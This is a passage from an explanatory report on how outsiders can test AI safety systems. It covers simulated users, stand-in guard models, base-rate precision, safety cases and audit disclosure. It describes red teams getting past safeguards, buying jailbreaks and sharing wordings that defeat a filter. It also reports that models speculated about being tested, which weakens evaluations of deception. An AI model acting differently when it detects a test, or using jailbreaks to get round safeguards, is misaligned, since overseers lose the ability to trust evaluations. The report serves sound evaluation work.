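Researchers also use language models to simulate users in long conversations with a chatbot, because hiring people for thousands of these conversations is expensive and exposing vulnerable people to an unsafe chatbot is unethical. Two large studies have measured how these simulated users differ from real users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play airline and retail customers talking to a customer service chatbot, GPT-5.2, in 165 tasks from an existing benchmark. They then gave 31 language models the same roles with the same chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. All had to name relevant conditions and choose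 the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and some could consult a chatbot. The researchers repeated the chatbot conversations with simulated patients.

| | Real people | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot completes the customer's task | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Short messages (simulated by GPT-4o) | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
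| Polite messages (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that change approach (GPT-4o) | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| User names a relevant medical condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% | Bean and colleagues |
| User chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% | Bean and colleagues |

In both studies, the chatbot appeared more helpful with simulated users than with real people. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and stay calm when something went wrong, while real customers wrote short, incomplete messages and complained. In 16 of the 30 medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the real patient's first message also described only part of the problem.

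Zhou and colleagues also combined behaviour, task success and users' ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

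Neither study tested a safety system, but the same habits could easily distort such a test. A harmful request is easier for a guard model to catch when a simulated user puts it into one complete message than when a real user spreads it over six fragments. After a refusal, a simulated user may be more likely than a real one to try another approach and less likely to insist or complain, so the simulation could give a wrong estimate of how many people get through on a second attempt.

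Simulated users can make a system look better or worse than it is, so researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the chatbot's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model that played the customer changed the chatbot's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that relies on simulated users could miss a filter that treats these speakers unfairly.

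Simulated users also vary too little. Bean and colleagues simulated ten conversations for each of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. For 26 of these combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The 300 conversations therefore provide little more information than 30 would, as with test prompts from a single template.

Some evidence is more favourable. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Bean's team used chatbots from 2024. Current models may play patients better, but the results from Zhou's team are a reason not to assume so.

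### Simulated vulnerable users

Tests of mental health safety depend heavily on simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), simulated users with five kinds of vulnerability, including psychosis, talked to nine chatbots, and automated judges scored every reply. The researchers designed these users as stress tests and did not calibrate them to real patients. *SimAI* (2026) simulated long conversations between 42 vulnerable users and three chatbots and found failures similar to those found when psychologists played the users.

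This agreement is encouraging, but psychologists playing patients are not real patients either. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation with a chatbot should look like. Clinicians may compare a simulated conversation with the therapy sessions they know, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly. A simulated patient may also reproduce a stereotype of an illness. Such tests can show that a chatbot sometimes encourages a delusion, which is reason enough to fix it, but they can't show how often this happens to real users.

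### Combining simulated users with real people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers should then report whether their main conclusions hold for both simulated users and people. If they adjust the simulator to resemble people, they should use separate sets of human conversations to adjust and evaluate it.

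The human results can also correct the simulated ones. Suppose researchers run thousands of scenarios with simulated users and test a random 100 of them with people. If the human and simulated results have a correlation of $r$ across scenarios, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on

$$\frac{100}{1-r^2}$$

scenarios tested with people. With a correlation of 0.9, the simulation makes 100 scenarios worth about 526. With 0.5, they are worth only 133. For naming medical conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the scenarios that simulated patients handled well and those that real people did. In such a case, even a million simulated conversations would add nothing to the 100 scenarios tested with people.

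## Deciding how far a result applies to the deployed system

Outside researchers mostly produce results about a set of test prompts, a batch of saved posts, an open model or a simulated population, but readers usually want to know about the deployed system and its real users. To check whether a result supports a broader claim, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking exactly what the claim is, what the test measured, and what evidence connects them. It gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This doesn't show that the system reasons like an expert mathematician, because expertise also takes common sense and adaptability, which the problems don't test.

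*External validity* means that a result obtained under test conditions also holds in real ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate it, but there is little official guidance on how to do so for safety systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, covers neither safeguard testing nor the interpretation of results.

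### What each claim assumes

The table shows what researchers must assume to support each kind of claim with each method, beyond doing the basic work correctly.

| Claim | Live test | Public traces | Stand-in | Stochastic model | Agent-based simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | The saved record is genuine | The post broke the rules, and the platform had time to act | The deployed system fails on the same input | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, but can suggest inputs to try |
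| The failure rate on a test set | The system didn't change or recognise the test | The platform, not the authors, removed the posts | Fidelity is high on this kind of item | Errors cluster as the model assumes | Simulated users write like real ones |
| The failure rate in real traffic | Reweighted test items match the traffic | The sample includes posts blocked before publication | Fidelity is also high on ordinary traffic | Items the platform never caught follow the same pattern | The mix of simulated users matches the real one |
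| One system is better than another | Nobody chose the inputs because they defeated one system | Both platforms host similar content and record removals alike | Both stand-ins err by similar amounts | The same model fits both systems | Users behave alike on both |
| A change would reduce harm | People who hit a block don't succeed another way | Nothing else changed at the same time | The deployed system reacts to the change as the stand-in does | The other probabilities stay the same | Real people react as the rules say |

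Suppose an open guard model misses 20% of a set of scam messages. A researcher who says that the deployed system also misses about 20% of them assumes that the two systems perform similarly on scam messages. A researcher who extends the figure to scams in real traffic also assumes that the test messages resemble real scams. If the researcher recommends a lower blocking threshold to reduce fraud, they assume that scammers won't respond by rewording their messages.

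### A checklist from a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, with evidence for every step. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The company pays a red team to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. It uses these times to estimate how much the safeguards would slow down real novices and how many novices would give up.

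The argument fails if the test doesn't resemble the deployment. Clymer and colleagues list four conditions for this, and outside researchers can check their own tests against the same list:

1. The test requests represent what people would ask for when pursuing the harm in question.
2. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones.
3. The testers are more competent than the attackers, with comparable resources and good incentives.
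4. The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment.

Representative requests are easiest to write when there are few ways to cause the harm. For something as varied as malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or similar to harmless ones. If people can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. Such a set contains only harmful requests, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

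The condition on safeguards can be hard to apply. When the imaginary company deploys its assistant, it repairs newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. In the test, it also repairs them after every three answered requests, so it can fix them sooner than it would in deployment. Clymer and colleagues still call the test conservative because experts in their example judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, the test would overstate the protection. Outsiders who test the live service with an ordinary account mostly avoid this problem.

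Account bans need separate treatment because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has little time left to look for weaknesses. The imaginary company tells testers when it would have banned them, and for each ban it adds to their score the time a second team needed to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester spends 40 hours on 20 answers and would have lost six accounts that each take five hours to replace, the score is 70 hours. Outsiders usually can't arrange this, but they can report how many requests they sent before the first ban.

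Few outside teams would meet the condition on competence. Members of the imaginary red team are hired for their skill, earn large sums for success, may search for months and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. If two students find nothing in a weekend, that is weak evidence of what an attacker could find in several months. If the students do get through, the result is worse for the company because they are inexperienced.

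The last condition has become harder to defend since 2025. Clymer and colleagues justified it partly by arguing that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. By May 2026, Apollo Research could list models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had speculated during evaluations about being in a test. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that involve helping novices cause mass harm, and this still seems sound. A model recognising that it is being tested is therefore a bigger problem for evaluations of deception than for evaluations of refusals.

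Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that too many cautious assumptions could amount to "crying wolf". Their argument also works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers, because the company may not have time to react.

### Which way a stand-in errs

Researchers can draw a firm conclusion from an imperfect stand-in if they know whether it is weaker or stronger than the deployed system. A weaker stand-in, called *conservative*, lets through at least as many harmful items as the deployed system, while a stronger one, called *generous*, lets through no more.

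| | Stand-in misses few harmful items | Stand-in misses many harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (weaker) | The deployed system misses few too | The deployed system may still be good |
| Generous (stronger) | The deployed system may still be bad | The deployed system misses many too |

If a conservative stand-in, one weaker than the deployed system, misses 8% of harmful requests, the deployed system misses at most 8%, which is reassuring. If the stand-in misses 30%, the company can reply that its real system has further defences. With a generous stand-in, one stronger than the deployed system, a 30% miss rate is a valid criticism because the deployed system must miss at least as much, but an 8% miss rate is not reassuring because the deployed system could miss more.

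OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers used a conservative stand-in for the full system. The classifiers can only block more requests, so the full system should stop at least the 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks that the model refused on its own. Gemma 4 was a generous stand-in for Bluesky's moderation because it was the stronger system. Someone who knew only this, and that Gemma 4 missed a third of unsafe posts, could have concluded that Bluesky missed at least a third.

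A stand-in that blocks less than the deployed system will usually also block fewer harmless items, so its false alarm rate is usually a lower bound on the deployed system's. The same stand-in can therefore overstate the deployed system's miss rate while understating its false alarm rate, and a report should give the direction of the error for each.

Researchers can be sure of the direction of the difference if they build the stand-in only by removing parts from the real system. Otherwise they have to argue for a direction or measure it on a sample, and such arguments can fail, as with the advice to treat static estimates of a ban's effect as upper bounds. If the direction is unknown, the fidelity bound still limits how far the block rates can differ. Evaluators with privileged access face the same problem. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers testing earlier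 "proxy" versions of a model to gain time, but describes how to define sufficient similarity to the final model as an open scientific question.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The safety case builds on a process that the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends to companies. Outside researchers can contribute to some of its steps more than others:

1. State the requirements. A company turns a usage policy, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that its safeguards prevent them, and names the attackers it has in mind. Outsiders can do the same with a published policy.
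2. Describe the safeguards. These include safeguards that stop harmful outputs, those that keep attackers off the service, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teaming and fixed test sets. The institute wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the company has collected.
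4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute suggests letting third parties criticise this justification and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

Most outside studies belong to the third step. A live test that finds serious failures can refute a company's justification without the company's help, but a test that finds none can't establish it, because the justification also depends on reassessments that only the company can promise. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a safety case should replace disconnected pieces of evidence with one argument that leads from the tests to the decision to deploy.

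### From a test set to real traffic

Precision can be much lower in traffic than on a balanced test, even if the error rates stay the same, as the calculation from SecureBio's test of Astra showed. Suppose a filter for hate speech catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The table shows the results for 100,000 posts from a balanced test and 100,000 from traffic in which 0.29% are hateful, the share that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter.

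| | Balanced test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 50,000 | 290 |
| Hateful posts blocked | 45,000 | 261 |
| Harmless posts blocked | 500 | 997 |
| Precision | 99% | 21% |

A company could truthfully advertise that 99% of blocks in its test were correct, even if about four out of five people whose posts it blocked in deployment had done nothing wrong. A precision of 21% is far too low for automatic removal, but it may be acceptable for a queue that people review, since about one post in five would be hateful.

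For other levels of prevalence, it is easiest to use odds. With prevalence $\pi$, miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, the odds that a blocked item is harmful are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-m}{f}$$

The second factor is 90 for this filter, so a block multiplies the odds by 90 whatever the prevalence. On a balanced test, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 90 to 1. In traffic, they start at about 1 to 344 and end at about 1 to 4. Violent hate made up only 0.025% of tweets, so a filter for it with the same error rates would have a precision of about 2%.

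To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.29%, the filter could wrongly block at most about one harmless post in 3,400. Researchers would need to test it on more than 10,000 harmless posts to show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was that low, even if it wrongly blocked none of them.

The error rates themselves can also change, because a filter makes more mistakes on some harmless posts than on others. If $w_j$ is the share of harmless traffic that belongs to type $j$, and $f_j$ is the false alarm rate for that type, the overall rate is

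$$f = \sum_j w_j f_j$$

Suppose the filter blocks 20% of harmless posts that contain crude insults and 0.1% of other harmless posts. If posts with insults make up 5% of the harmless posts in the test, the false alarm rate is about 1.1%. If they make up 15% of harmless posts in deployment, the false alarm rate rises to about 3.1% and precision falls to about 8%.

Real classifiers have this problem. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. They argue that benchmarks understate the difficulty because merely offensive content is much more common in real traffic. Test sets can also be harder than traffic, as the biosecurity tests of Astra probably were, so researchers shouldn't assume the correction always goes the same way. They need the share of each type of content in real traffic to make the correction.

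### Can black-box tests support assurance?

Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators rely on their own judgment of which ones are relevant and miss failures outside typical test sets. Casper and colleagues also warn that audits could be manipulated, and Apollo Research points to models that recognise when they are being tested. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for going beyond black-box methods.

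Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further arguments against testing only the finished model shortly before release. Some severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on company procedures that evaluators cannot observe by prompting the model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment, whether staff read the warnings, and how they respond.

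*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. They argue that auditors can definitively attribute black-box evidence to the system because they observe what it does, whereas code or training data show only what it might do. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat, and auditors can use the same test on systems with different designs or after an update. Companies have found this view convenient. Casper and colleagues quote Google as telling the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

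The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal what a developer intends or whether it follows good practice, and that auditors sometimes need more access. The US agency NTIA takes a similar position in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). It says researchers can conduct adversarial reviews of public systems without special access, but full assurance will often require the company's collaboration.

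Black-box tests can support assurance about ordinary use, provided the sample is representative and the system doesn't recognise the test. A random sample of 10,000 posts gives a good estimate of a filter's error rates on posts like those, however many other posts are possible. Black-box tests give much weaker assurance against a skilled attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. A chat service that blocks 99.9% of harmful requests may still fail every time on one particular wording, which attackers can share. White-box access makes the search for weaknesses more efficient, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist.

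Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which shows how much the audit's conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company promises a miss rate of at most 1%, and an auditor sends 300 independent harmful prompts.

| Prompts that get through | If the auditor must prove that the promise is broken | If the company must prove that it is kept |
|---|---|---|
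| 0 | The company passes | The company passes |
| 2 | The company passes | The company fails |
| 8 | The company fails | The company fails |

If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, two or more prompts would get through about 80% of the time, and two or fewer about 42% of the time. Two misses are therefore weak evidence either way, and whether the company passes depends on who has the burden of proof. Deeper access may provide better evidence, but it is up to lawmakers to decide who bears that burden.

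Better access doesn't guarantee better evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research favours deep access but partly agrees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little value if evaluators have too little access, too few resources or no influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Redactions can also keep the evidence from readers, as in METR's report on Anthropic.

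### When a company says the study doesn't reflect real use

Companies often respond to an unfavourable study by saying that it doesn't reflect how people use the product. This can be a good objection, as it was when Anthropic questioned the interface used in the voting study. But the objection can mean several things, and each requires different data.

| What the company may mean | Data that would settle it |
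|---|---|
| Users rarely send such inputs | A random sample of real traffic, labelled under a published rule |
| Users have a different interface | The same inputs sent through both interfaces on the same day |
| Ordinary accounts face further measures, such as bans | The number of harmful requests that accounts get answered before a ban |
| The system has changed since the study | A new run of the same inputs, graded by the same rule |

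The objection that a study's prompts don't resemble typical traffic is irrelevant if the study claims only that a failure exists. It is also weak against tests of deliberate misuse, because people who want to build a weapon don't behave like typical users. Rare requests can still matter on a large service. Suppose 30% of a study's harmful prompts got through, and the company replies that only 0.01% of its messages resemble them. If both figures are correct and the service receives 100 million messages a day, about 3,000 harmful ones get through.

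For claims about traffic, the most useful data would be a labelled random sample like the one Tonneau and colleagues made for Twitter, together with the system's decision on each item. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a random sample of 33,000 posts would contain about 96 hateful ones, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. If three people label each post, at 100 posts an hour each, the work takes about 1,000 hours in total. A large platform can easily afford that. Unlike outsiders, it can also include the posts it blocked before publication.

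A company that runs a chat service would have to protect users' privacy. It could do so by letting an independent team label the sample on the company's premises and publish only the counts, the labelling rule and the sampling method. A company that won't release any such data may still be right about the study, but its reply is untested. Journalists and regulators should give that reply no more weight than the study's own assumption that its prompts resemble real ones.

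### What a report should disclose

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked how often evaluators report these details. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems, written by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information).

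| What the report should describe | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How it worked | 1.15 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access and resources, and none gave comprehensive information. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report with a low score may describe excellent work. But its readers can't tell whether the evaluators tested with the safeguards on or off.

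A report on a closed safety system should state at least six things. The examples come from an invented study in which researchers test an open guard model in place of a chat service's fraud filter and find that the model misses 20% of scam prompts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Black-box, through two ordinary paid accounts. The company didn't know about the test. |
| Interface | The web app with its default settings. |
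| Dates | 2 to 20 November 2026. Fifty prompts, repeated daily, showed no change. |
| Stand-in | The guard model's name, version and threshold. It agreed with the service on 85% of 200 scam prompts. |
| Assumptions | The test scams resemble real ones, and the 200 prompts represent the full set. |
| Direction of error | The guard model blocked 24 of the 200 prompts that the service allowed, and the service blocked 6 that the guard model allowed. The service's miss rate is therefore probably higher than 20%. |

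Staufer and colleagues would add who did the work, who paid for it, who reviewed it and how to report a mistake. They also recommend stating what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model, a change to one of the system's components or a new use for the system. In the invented study, a new version of the fraud filter would make the result obsolete.

A paper should say whether its main figure is likely too high or too low for the deployed system, and say so next to the figure rather than in a list of limitations at the end. In the invented study, the two systems' disagreements on the 200 prompts imply that the service misses about 29% of the scams. A summary that gives only the guard model's 20% miss rate would make the service look better than that evidence suggests.
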